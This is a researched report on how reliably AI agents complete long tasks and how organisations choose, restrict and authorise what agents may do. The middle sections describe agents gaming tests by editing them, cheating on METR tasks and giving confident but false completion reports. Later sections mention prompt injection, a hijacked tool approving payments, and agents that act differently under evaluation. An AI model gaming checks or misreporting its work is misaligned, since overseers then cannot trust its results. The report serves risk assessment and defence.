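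The argument for checking early therefore depends on factors the calculation leaves out. A person can read ten steps more carefully than a hundred, and an error caught at step 10 can't affect the next 90. Some actions also can't be undone, which is why IMDA recommends human approval before irreversible or high-stakes ones.

Companies already limit how many steps agents take on their own. Ritchie and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 306 practitioners in which 68% of the agents in use took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene.

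### Measuring length in human time

Steps are an awkward unit for measuring task length, because one agent may edit ten files in a single action while another takes ten actions to do the same. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead measures a task by how long it takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the same measure for an 80% success rate.

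METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task, fits an S-shaped curve of the agent's success rate against human time, and finds the human times at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%. A 12-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult a task is, measured by how long it takes people, and not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish several times faster than people.

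The table gives METR's estimates from its suite of 228 tasks, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* listed them in October 2026. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model and release date | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
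| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

Among models released since 2023, the 50% horizon has doubled about every 129 days. As of December 2026, the newest models are several generations beyond those in the table. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

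The 80% horizon is a better guide to what an accounts office could hand over, but one failure in five is still far too many for supplier payments, where an office would want a success rate closer to 99%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

The estimates for long tasks are also uncertain. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR regards horizons above 16 hours as unreliable. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had to estimate the rest. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a mistake in its statistical model had lowered its estimates of recent AI models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

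In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much METR's results depend on its figures for how long tasks take humans. Systematic errors in these figures as large as the typical differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore better evidence of how fast agents are improving than of what a particular agent can do.

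### Ord's half-life and the objections to it

The philosopher Toby Ord noticed that METR's early data resembled the *p*ⁿ model, with minutes of human work in place of steps. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. Its success rate then declines exponentially with task length, as in radioactive decay, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour would succeed on 71% of half-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks.

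This model gives an agent's success rate on tasks of any length from one number. It implies that the 80% horizon is always about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. It also suggests that agents fail at long tasks because those tasks contain more subtasks, and failing any one of them means failing the whole task.

METR's later figures don't fit Ord's prediction well. With a half-life of 12 hours, Claude Opus 4.6 should have an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours, but METR estimates 70 minutes. For all six models in the table, the 80% horizon is between a tenth and a quarter of the 50% horizon. METR reads both horizons from the same fitted curve, so this is only an indirect test, but all six 80% horizons are shorter than Ord predicted.

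Ord has since changed his mind, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* he credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton used a slightly more general formula, in which the failure rate can rise or fall during a task, and found that it falls. Agents therefore do better than Ord first predicted on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

A mixture of tasks could produce this pattern. An agent that handles half of all tasks well at almost any length, and usually fails at the other half, will fail many short tasks and still complete a fair number of long ones. METR's results for GPT-5 show something similar. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the model's 50% horizon, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With an even chance on every task,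 it would have succeeded in all six attempts on fewer than 2% of them.

A further objection is that tasks don't get harder for an AI at a steady rate as the time they take people increases. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AIs and found that difficulty hardly increases between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. If the failure rate per minute were constant, an agent that succeeds on 98% of two-minute tasks would succeed on only 74% of 30-minute ones. Difficulty rises steeply beyond 30 minutes, so an agent whose time horizon grows from three minutes to 30 has improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours.

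These objections matter most to someone who needs high reliability. Under Ord's original formula, an agent with a 12-hour half-life has a 99% chance of completing a task that takes about ten minutes. If the agent's failure rate is highest at the start of a task, its chance is lower than that.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers use two measures of repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. An agent with a 70% chance of success on every attempt would succeed at least once in three attempts 97% of the time, but on all three only 34% of the time. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test several versions and discard the bad ones. An accounts office that runs the same agent every month can't discard a wrong payment, so it needs a high pass^k.

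Published scores often don't show the difference. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes many papers for reporting only the success rate on a first attempt, often from a single run.

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, gave the same tasks repeatedly to agents that operate a desktop computer. An agent using GPT-5 succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of tasks, but all ten times on only about 36%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was steadier, succeeding in 70% of individual runs and in all three attempts on 61% of tasks. If its failures had been independent and equally likely on every task, it would have succeeded all three times on only 35%, so its failures were concentrated in particular tasks, as GPT-5's were in METR's tests.

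Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues then looked for the causes. Language models choose each word partly at random, but removing that randomness didn't make agents reliable. The share of tasks completed on all three attempts rose for two small models and fell for another. Cosmetic changes to the screen reduced Claude's share from 61% to 56%.

Clearer instructions helped more. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to spell out what counted as success, the share of tasks that GPT-5 completed in all three attempts rose from 45% to 58%, and Claude's share rose from 61% to 67%. The researchers based the rewrites on the program that marked the results, so to write instructions this clear, a user would have to know in advance exactly how they would judge the work.

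Explaining a failure also helped. In another test, which allowed up to five retries, Kimi 2.5's share rose from 36% to 50% when it learned only that it had failed, and to 63% when a simulated user told it what was wrong. A reviewer who rejects an agent's work at a checkpoint should therefore give a reason.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured the consistency of 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on each of 165 general research tasks and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks. Their consistency score is 1 if an agent always succeeds or always fails at each task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores only 0.36.

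Consistency was low for all the models, and newer ones didn't reliably improve on both sets of tasks. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to do a task. Many models also gave different results when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning, although they handled technical faults such as tool timeouts well.

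An agent can also be consistently wrong. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave 13 agents three attempts at each of a set of analytical tasks, in which they had to decide whether to go ahead, divert or stop. On tasks where the right decision was to divert, 11 of the 13 agents had no task that they got right on all three attempts, and the best agent got 11% of the tasks right on all three. The agents repeated their failures across attempts, so a majority vote of three runs would not have fixed them.

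### Failures that look like success

People usually learn how a task went from the agent's own final message. The model that did the task writes this message from the same conversation, so any false belief that misled it during the task can also make its report wrong. An invoice agent may report that it has paid a supplier when the bank has only queued the payment. If the agent never opened the second page of overdue invoices, it will honestly report that none remain.

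Some wrong results are plausible enough that nobody questions them. In one task in Ritchie and colleagues' shop, the date was September 2025 and the agent had to find orders from 25 to 31 August. Kimi K2 Turbo searched August 2024 but gave the year as 2025 in its answer. A manager would see a list with the right dates and could find the mistake only by comparing it with the order database. Another agent, running GPT-5, had to identify support tickets that belonged under "returns". It retrieved every relevant ticket but left out one from a customer who wanted a refund for a package that had already arrived. An omission is even harder to spot because the report contains nothing false.

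Specification gaming can also look like success, as when an agent told to fix failing tests edits the tests so that they pass. Metavert cites a May 2026 METR report in which reviewers rechecked runs that had been scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours, and judged at least 16% of those runs illegitimate. The reviewers were checking METR's automatic scores, not the agents' own reports, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents falsely report that they have finished. But an office that relied on a similar automatic check would have accepted the illegitimate runs.

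METR's estimate of the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it treated runs in which the model cheated. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust.

An agent can pass a test without cheating and still produce an unusable result. METR found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. METR (2026) also reported that Claude Mythos 5 solved problems that no earlier public model it had tested could solve, yet chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. An agent that chooses the wrong measure can score well on it and report that score truthfully.

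One remedy is to ask the agent how confident it is and check the doubtful cases. Rabanser and colleagues tested two properties this requires. Calibration means that an agent's confidence matches its success rate, so that it succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination means that it reports more confidence when it has succeeded than when it has failed. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence every time has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its reports don't help find the failures. Recent models were clearly better calibrated than older ones. Their discrimination generally improved on customer-service tasks but not on general research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A manager who reviewed only the low-confidence results would therefore miss many errors.

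### What more capable models have changed

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the more open-ended research tasks. The most recent models broke the rules of the customer-service tasks much less often, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation for every model was charging or refunding the wrong amount, an error that would worry an accounts office. Another AI model judged the violations, and the study covers only two sets of tasks with one harness for each, so a well-designed agent for a narrow job might do considerably better.

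Newer models still do much more than their predecessors on tasks whose results a computer can check. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on such tasks. Progress is slower where the work requires judgment. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. However, the staff rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

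Real work is often harder for agents than benchmarks suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how its own coding agents performed on research tasks inside the company. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that, without human help, the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs, but failed about 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a trained model. An average success rate would hide this range, so a company needs figures for the specific task it wants to delegate. In a separate test, described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

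*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the 80% horizons seen in real work at OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's data for the same models. By Naam's figures, the real horizons are roughly 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The comparison is rough, because the extrapolation relies on a general capability index and some tasks employees assign may be impossible. Even if the comparison exaggerated the gap tenfold, a company that relied on the benchmark would still give its agents tasks three or four times too long.

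Better models also lead people to delegate longer tasks. If an agent makes a tenth as many errors per step but its owner gives it tasks ten times as long, it will fail about as often as before, and someone will have more steps to check and undo after each failure. An office gets the full benefit of a more reliable model only if it keeps the agent's tasks the same length.

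## Deciding which tasks an agent may be given

The same agent can be reliable at one task and poor at another, so an organisation controls much of its risk by choosing which tasks to delegate. It should make this choice before it decides on access or supervision. It asks whether a simpler system would do the job. If not, it estimates how much harm an agent could cause and how likely that is, then permits all, part or none of the task.

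### Whether the task needs an agent

Sometimes the best option is to stop doing the task. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organisations to consider "reducing or eliminating low-value processes", which may be less risky than giving them to an agent. The Government of Canada tells its employees to ask whether an agent is the best way to solve the problem, and whether the government already has a similar agent they could use or copy.

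Arora and colleagues turn this question into a short document, the Agency Justification Record, which a team completes before it chooses a design. A task is a strong candidate for an agent if it meets most of six criteria:

1. Nobody can reliably fix the number or order of steps in advance.
2. The work depends on material that fixed rules handle badly, such as letters or clinical notes.
3. The task involves inspecting or changing other systems, as well as producing text.
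4. Success criteria or intermediate checks can reveal a bad run before it does harm.
5. The team can limit the harm, for example through reversible actions or human approval, and can specify those limits before deployment.
6. The team has named a measurable advantage over the simpler alternative and a way to check for it.

The first three criteria identify tasks where an agent would be useful, and the next two identify those where its mistakes would be tolerable. The two groups often conflict. An agent has the greatest advantage over a fixed workflow on open-ended tasks, but Rabanser and colleagues found the least improvement in reliability on those tasks.

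The last criterion prevents a team from deciding afterwards what counts as success. A hospital might require its agent to cut discharge delays by at least 20% across 90 patient episodes. If the agent cuts them by only 8%, the hospital will already have agreed that the improvement doesn't justify the extra complexity.

Arora and colleagues also rule out an agent, no matter how many criteria the task meets, if a fixed workflow already performs well enough, if nobody can verify the outcome, if the actions are irreversible or high-stakes, or if a team wants several agents only because the design looks neat.

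In one of two worked examples of the record, a proposed agent would read changes to a company's code, apply style rules and post comments for developers. It would be fairly safe, because it could only read the code and a developer would check each comment. But Arora and colleagues reject it in favour of a simple pipeline that prompts a model, because the steps are predictable, the rules are explicit, the agent would have little to do in other systems and the expected gain is small.

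The other example is a group of agents that prepares patients to leave hospital by comparing medication lists, dealing with insurers, booking appointments and drafting instructions. It meets all six criteria. High-stakes actions are supposed to rule out an agent, but here a clinician takes them. The agents may never sign a discharge order, change a standing medication order or send instructions to a patient. Safety still depends on how well the clinician checks their work, because a wrong dose in a draft could end up in a signed order and injure the patient.

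An accounts office could divide its invoice work in the same way. A fixed workflow can match invoices to purchase orders by number. An agent is better suited to reading a long email exchange to find out why a delivery never arrived. A person still approves the payments.

### What an organisation must settle first

Even a suitable task may not be ready to delegate. The Government of Canada tells employees to consider an agent only when all four of these conditions hold:

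- they have clearly defined the intended outcomes;
- the boundaries of the agent's decisions are explicit;
- they have designated who is accountable;
- they can test, monitor and manage the risks throughout the system's life.

The instruction "Clear this month's overdue supplier invoices" is too vague to meet the first condition. The second requires a rule about, for instance, whether the agent may dispute an invoice or only report a problem. The third requires a named person to answer for the agent's work, with a delegate for absences. Testing the agent on last year's invoices may not be enough to meet the fourth. If the office usually discovers a misdirected payment only when a supplier complains two months later, it can't monitor that risk well enough to delegate payments.

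According to Canada's guide, agents are likely to be most valuable on tasks that are repeatable, time-consuming and verifiable. Many repeatable tasks vary in their details, so a fixed workflow may not be enough. For example, an IT department receives support requests every day, and each describes a different problem.

An agent saves little time if checking its work takes as long as doing it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use its models, found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of agents' tool calls, the individual actions they take through software. People can run code to see whether it works, whereas checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort.

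### Estimating harm and likelihood

IMDA assesses the risk of a task by how severe a failure would be and how likely it is. Its framework lists factors that affect each, with examples of lower and higher risk.

| Affects | Factor | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Domain | Summarising internal meetings | Carrying out financial transactions |
| Severity | Sensitive data | Public information only | Customers' personal data |
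| Severity | Access to external systems | Internal or sandboxed tools only | Sending data to other companies' services |
| Severity | Scope of actions | Reading a database | Changing a database, or operating any program on a computer |
| Severity | Reversibility | Scheduling a meeting | Emailing people outside the organisation |
| Likelihood | Freedom to set the workflow | Following a written procedure | Choosing every step |
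| Likelihood | Complexity | Listing the action points from a meeting | Applying a nuanced data-sharing policy |
| Likelihood | Exposure to outside content | A knowledge base that trusted staff maintain | The open web |
| Likelihood | Who provides the agent | The organisation itself | A vendor that discloses little |
| Likelihood | System design | One agent following a sequence | Several agents passing work to each other |

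External systems appear under both headings because they can make a failure more severe and more likely. An agent that is able to send data out can do more damage, since it may leak the data or overload another company's service. Reading outside material makes a failure more likely because it exposes the agent to prompt injection, in which the agent wrongly treats text in that material as an instruction.

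Sensitive data poses a greater risk if the agent has a memory that lasts between sessions, since it may store the data and reveal it later. Reversing an action in the software may not undo its effects elsewhere. If an agent deletes an order from its own records, for instance, the supplier may still have a binding contract. With an outside vendor's agent, the organisation may not be able to see why a failure occurred or prevent the next one.

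IMDA gives no weights for these factors and no formula for combining them, but a rough estimate of expected loss can help. For example, an agent might schedule 1,000 meetings and get 2% of them wrong, with each mistake costing £5 to fix, for a total loss of £100. Another agent that makes 1,000 payments and wrongly sends one of them, worth £20,000, to a fraudster has a twentieth of the error rate but loses 200 times as much. If a single mistake could bankrupt the company or injure someone, the worst case matters more than the average loss.

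Scoring each factor separately can also miss dangerous combinations. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance describes a hypothetical organisation that gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a low-risk tool that the agent uses, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The records appear to show a trusted agent doing its job, so the organisation is slow to notice. To find such routes, IMDA recommends taint tracing, which means mapping workflows to see how untrusted data could move through the system.

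### Permitting, restricting or refusing a task

Dayos, a Singapore-based company that sells software for automating office work, told IMDA how it sorted its own IT support requests. Before its agent went live, the company scored each type of request on how serious a mistake by the agent would be, whether someone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then used the scores to place each type in one of three tiers.

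| Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 60%: low severity, fully reversible | Password resets, access requests, status enquiries | Proposes a solution and adjusts it until the user is satisfied; no engineer takes part, but a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks |
| 30%: moderate severity, partly reversible | Updates to the list of accounts, failed connections between programs | Investigates and proposes a repair; an engineer must approve it before anything happens |
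| 10%: high severity, hard to reverse | Releases of live software, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

Asking about human review at this stage was sensible, because requiring an engineer's approval achieves little if no engineer has time to consider each request. The tiers also let Dayos automate most tickets without trusting the agent with all of them. As safeguards improve, the company plans to reconsider some of the work it now withholds from the agent.

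Dayos reports that it replaced its old ticketing system in 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. It reports no error rates or audit results, so its account shows how a company can divide up tasks, but not whether this division was safe. The 60% is a share of tickets, and because these were the simplest tickets, they probably made up a smaller share of the work.

Some of the tiers are questionable too. Dayos treats password resets as fully reversible, but if an intruder posing as an employee obtains one, a second reset won't retrieve any files the intruder has copied. Requiring the user's confirmation doesn't prevent this, because the user may be the intruder. Access requests are in the lowest-risk tier and permission changes are in the highest, although granting someone access often means changing a permission. The agent also judges how urgent and complex each ticket is. If it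 mistakes a security change for a routine request, it may handle the ticket without an engineer, unless its permissions prevent this.

Bank of Singapore, a private bank, has to document where its clients' wealth came from. Its agents extract figures from tax and property documents, draft a memo and check it, while people validate the result and make every decision about the client. The drug company MSD grades its agents on five levels of agency and reviews those at higher levels more closely. Agents at the lower levels get a light review, those in the middle need an impact assessment, and the company's technical architects review those at the top.

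An organisation may also rule out a particular product for a task that another agent could do. IMDA advises against using OpenClaw, as it stands, in mission-critical environments, including systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions. OpenClaw is the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails, and IMDA notes that its developers launched it with limited security controls.

### Whether there should be a ceiling

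IMDA accepts that some risk always remains and leaves each organisation to decide how much it can tolerate. In May 2026, six cyber security agencies went further in the Australian Signals Directorate guidance, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. The advice is not law, but it comes from national agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States.

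The agencies argue that the methods for securing agents are immature. Security tools have gaps, existing tests only partly reflect real conditions, and agents may behave differently during evaluation. Until practices, tests and standards mature, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritise containing damage over efficiency.

A strict reading of the advice would rule out both the hospital discharge agents and Bank of Singapore's memo-writing agents because they handle sensitive data, even though people make the final decisions. But the same guidance recommends human approval before an agent resets a system or deletes critical records, neither of which is low-risk. The approvals could be a safeguard in case agents stray from harmless work, or the agencies may expect some organisations to give agents riskier tasks anyway. The guidance doesn't specify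 how low the risk must be.

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) propose limiting an agent's autonomy rather than its tasks. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints. They reviewed agent products and research against 14 values, including privacy, safety and efficiency, and considered how benefits and risks change as the model controls more of what the software does. More autonomy could make an agent more helpful, but it also increased the risks to privacy, safety and security.

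Mitchell and colleagues' argument depends mainly on who decides what the agent can do. In less autonomous systems, developers choose which functions exist, so they can block communication with outsiders, for example. An agent that can create and run any program could give itself a function nobody anticipated, including one that overrides human control. They found no clear benefit to weigh against this danger and prefer semi-autonomous systems, although they add that the balance of risks and benefits depends on the task and on how people are involved.

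They support the case for human control with a false alarm from 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and discovered the error. The example supports the kind of human control in which people can consult independent evidence. Someone who approves an agent's action after reading only the agent's own summary has no such evidence.

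The paper's definition of full autonomy is not entirely consistent. Its table of autonomy levels includes any model that creates and runs new code, which would cover ordinary coding agents, but the definition in the text would exclude a coding agent confined to a sandbox. Under the text's definition, a company could accept the whole argument and still give a well-constrained agent a sensitive task. The analysis is also qualitative, so it can't measure how much risk each increase in autonomy adds.

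Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, define fully autonomous AI differently, as a system that can set its own objectives without responsible human oversight. They answer the objection that keeping people involved slows progress by arguing that removing people would make them redundant and deprive them of control. This is a reason to keep people involved even if progress slows, but it doesn't show that their involvement would make the results safer. Unlike the cyber agencies, they reject any time limit on their position, because they think some of their arguments will remain valid however good AI becomes.

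### The case for allowing more

Refusing to use an agent has drawbacks too. If an agent would do a job faster or better than the people who do it now, a limit that keeps it from the job preserves their delays and mistakes. A tired clerk, like an agent, can pay a duplicate invoice. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that some supporters of full autonomy hope strong AI could counterbalance human error and irrationality.

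The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers human involvement important where wrong decisions could cause serious harm, as in finance, healthcare and policing. But it warns that people often can't keep up with the speed of decisions, and that their own biases and errors can add to the risk. To judge an agent fairly, we should therefore compare it, with its safeguards, to the way people do the task now. The comparison should also account for scale, because a thousand offices using the same agent may all make the same mistake on the same day, whereas a thousand clerks make different ones.

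Anthropic, which sells agents, argues that people give them less autonomy than they can handle. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic also opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action, arguing that they would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

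Anthropic's evidence suggests that most current use is fairly harmless. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible and 73% appeared to have some human involvement. Claude classified the actions and often reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether some of the actions were real or simulated.

Even 0.8% of this sample is about 8,000 actions. If every action had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a third of 50-action tasks would include at least one irreversible action, although such actions probably cluster in certain jobs. The figures also don't measure how often agents cause harm. Experience mostly from software can't establish that a higher ceiling would be safe in medicine or banking, where agents have so far done much less.

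### Evidence that could settle the dispute

A trial in Utah is producing evidence on a task that the cyber agencies' advice would exclude. Since January 2026, the state has allowed a system made by Doctronic to process prescription renewals. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes the system as an autonomous AI agent and reports that the pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions. According to Fortune (2026), the pilot excludes injections and drugs for pain and ADHD. Physicians check the system's recommendations at first, and the company plans to review a random 10% of cases later.

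Doctronic's AI system recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician, according to state data reported by TechTarget. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, but the state has started an independent review.

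At these rates, the system would recommend 720 renewals for every 1,000 requests, and physicians would disagree with about 65 of them. If reviewers saw only a random tenth of cases, they would find six or seven of those 65. In January, Doctronic told Fortune that its system matched clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time, though that figure may not measure the same thing as the pilot's 91%. A critic replied that even a small error rate can do real harm at scale. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* that Utah's medical board wants the state to halt the pilot.

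Agreement rates can't resolve this argument. A disagreement might concern a dangerous prescription or a minor difference in judgment, and two physicians reviewing the same request might also disagree. The figures also leave out patients who run out of medicine while waiting for an appointment, and the pilot is partly meant to help them. A better study would give the same requests to the system and to physicians working as they normally do, and ask independent reviewers to judge the decisions without knowing who made them. It would count serious errors separately from minor ones and include the harm that delay causes.

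The study would also need to be large, because the errors that matter most are rare. If an agent completes *n* independent cases with no serious error, evaluators can be 95% confident that its true rate of serious errors is below about 3/*n*. It would take about 3,000 cases without a serious error to show that the rate is below one in 1,000, and about 30,000 to show that it is below one in 10,000. The cases would have to resemble those the agent will handle later.

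The cyber agencies' main concern is attack, and even 30,000 flawless cases would not show that an agent can resist it. Ordinary cases arrive more or less by chance, but an attacker searches for a request that makes the agent fail and then repeats it. Testing for this requires skilled people to try to make the agent misuse its access while it has the same tools and safeguards it will have at work.

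The agencies haven't said what results would justify relaxing their advice. They could follow the rule that Arora and colleagues apply to single projects, and state in advance the error rates and resistance to attack required before agents may do a type of task. Until there is evidence that agents meet those requirements, the low-risk limit is a sensible default for actions that are hard to reverse or that an attacker could profit from. The case for the limit is weaker where an agent only prepares work on sensitive material, cannot send anything out, and gives its draft to someone who checks it against the original documents.

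## Granting and limiting an agent's permissions

An accounts office that lets an agent pay invoices still has to decide which payments the agent may make. It can then enforce those limits in its software, so that a request outside them fails whatever the agent's model outputs.

### One payment from proposal to record

Suppose the agent proposes to pay £3,200 to Harris Joinery, a supplier on the list that the finance manager approved. In a well-designed system, the payment goes through six steps:

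1. The model produces a structured request that names the action, the invoice, the supplier and the amount. No money moves yet.
2. The payment service checks the agent's identity, using a cryptographic key that belongs to this agent alone.
3. The service looks up the agent's delegated authority. It finds that the finance manager has allowed the agent to pay approved invoices of up to £5,000 each until Friday evening.
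4. Policy software compares the request with that authority and with the office's own rules. It confirms that the invoice is approved and unpaid, and that the money would go to the bank account on file for Harris. It then allows the payment, refuses it or holds it for a person.
5. If the software allows the payment, the service issues a credential that works only for this payment, and the payment tool sends the instruction to the bank.
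6. The service records the request, the authority behind it, the decision and the bank's reply.

The model takes part only in the first step. It can make a bad request if it misreads its instructions or relies on a fraudulent email, but it can't influence the later checks. Those checks don't catch everything, because if someone has approved a false invoice from Harris, a request to pay it will satisfy every rule and the money will go out.

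### Why the check comes before every action

Checking an agent's permissions only once, when it starts work, is simpler, but the agent may work for hours and the check would miss later changes that affect whether it should still act. If the agent is due to pay an invoice, for example, a colleague may pay it by hand first, a manager may withdraw permission, or someone may edit the supplier's bank details.

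The Australian Signals Directorate guidance describes a hypothetical customer-support agent whose owner adds a scheduling component from another company and grants broad access at start-up. The agent keeps relying on those saved permissions, so an attacker who takes over the component can reach sensitive account functions. The attacker then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The guidance recommends that a central service decide whether to allow each request while the agent is running.

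The check should also come immediately before the action. If an approved payment waits in a queue for an hour, the service should check it again before releasing it. Otherwise two requests to pay the same invoice could both pass the check while the invoice is still marked unpaid.

Some checks need to happen only once per task. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) includes among these the checks that depend only on the agent itself, such as whether it has a registered owner and whether anyone has altered its definition since registration. Each step then requires only the checks that depend on the proposed action or on what has happened so far.

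### What a sound grant contains

A grant is the record that gives an agent its authority. IMDA and the Australian Signals Directorate largely agree on what makes one safe:

- It follows least privilege, so the agent gets only the access its task requires. The invoice agent needs to read delivery notes but not payroll records. The cyber agencies' examples of excessive access include a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.
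- It has a time limit. The agent's credentials expire when the job ends, so anyone who steals them later gets nothing.
- The agent cannot transfer it. If the agent needs help from a second agent, the second one gets its own grant, with its own expiry and a recorded chain of authority.
- A person can revoke it at any time.
- It conveys no more power than the person granting it has. A clerk who may not pay more than £1,000 cannot authorise an agent to do so.

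Time limits and revocation support each other. Some services accept a credential until it expires, without checking whether it has been revoked. If a credential for such a service lasts an hour, revoking it may take up to an hour to have any effect.

The ban on transfer matters most when one agent calls another. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini, says the second agent should have only the permissions that both agents hold. Suppose the invoice agent may pay any approved supplier up to £5,000, and a second agent may pay up to £20,000, but only to utility companies. When the invoice agent calls it, the second agent may pay only approved utility companies, up to £5,000. Without this rule, the invoice agent could get around its limit by asking an agent with a higher one to pay.

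Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, described to IMDA how it limits an agent that runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists the employee records the agent may use, the rules for expense claims and a ceiling for the total bank transfer, set at the sum of base salaries plus a margin. Bank details and salaries stay inside secure hardware, and the agent receives only reference numbers for employees. The hardware blocks any action the credential does not allow.

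This grant is narrow, expires after one payroll cycle and comes from someone with authority over payroll. Its ceiling limits the total without ensuring that each person gets the right amount. If base salaries come to £200,000 and the margin is 5%, the agent could overpay expenses by £10,000 without exceeding the ceiling. Terminal 3 reports no error rates or results from attempted attacks.

### Proving whom an agent acts for

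Many agents log in with their user's password, so the service can't distinguish the agent from the user and gives it the same access. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the danger with an agent that logs in to a medical portal as a physician. The portal gives it all the patient's records, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can process only text, so it makes a diagnosis without the video, and the physician overlooks its standard warning that it may not have used all the information. If the portal had been able to identify the agent as text-only, it could have asked a person to watch the video.

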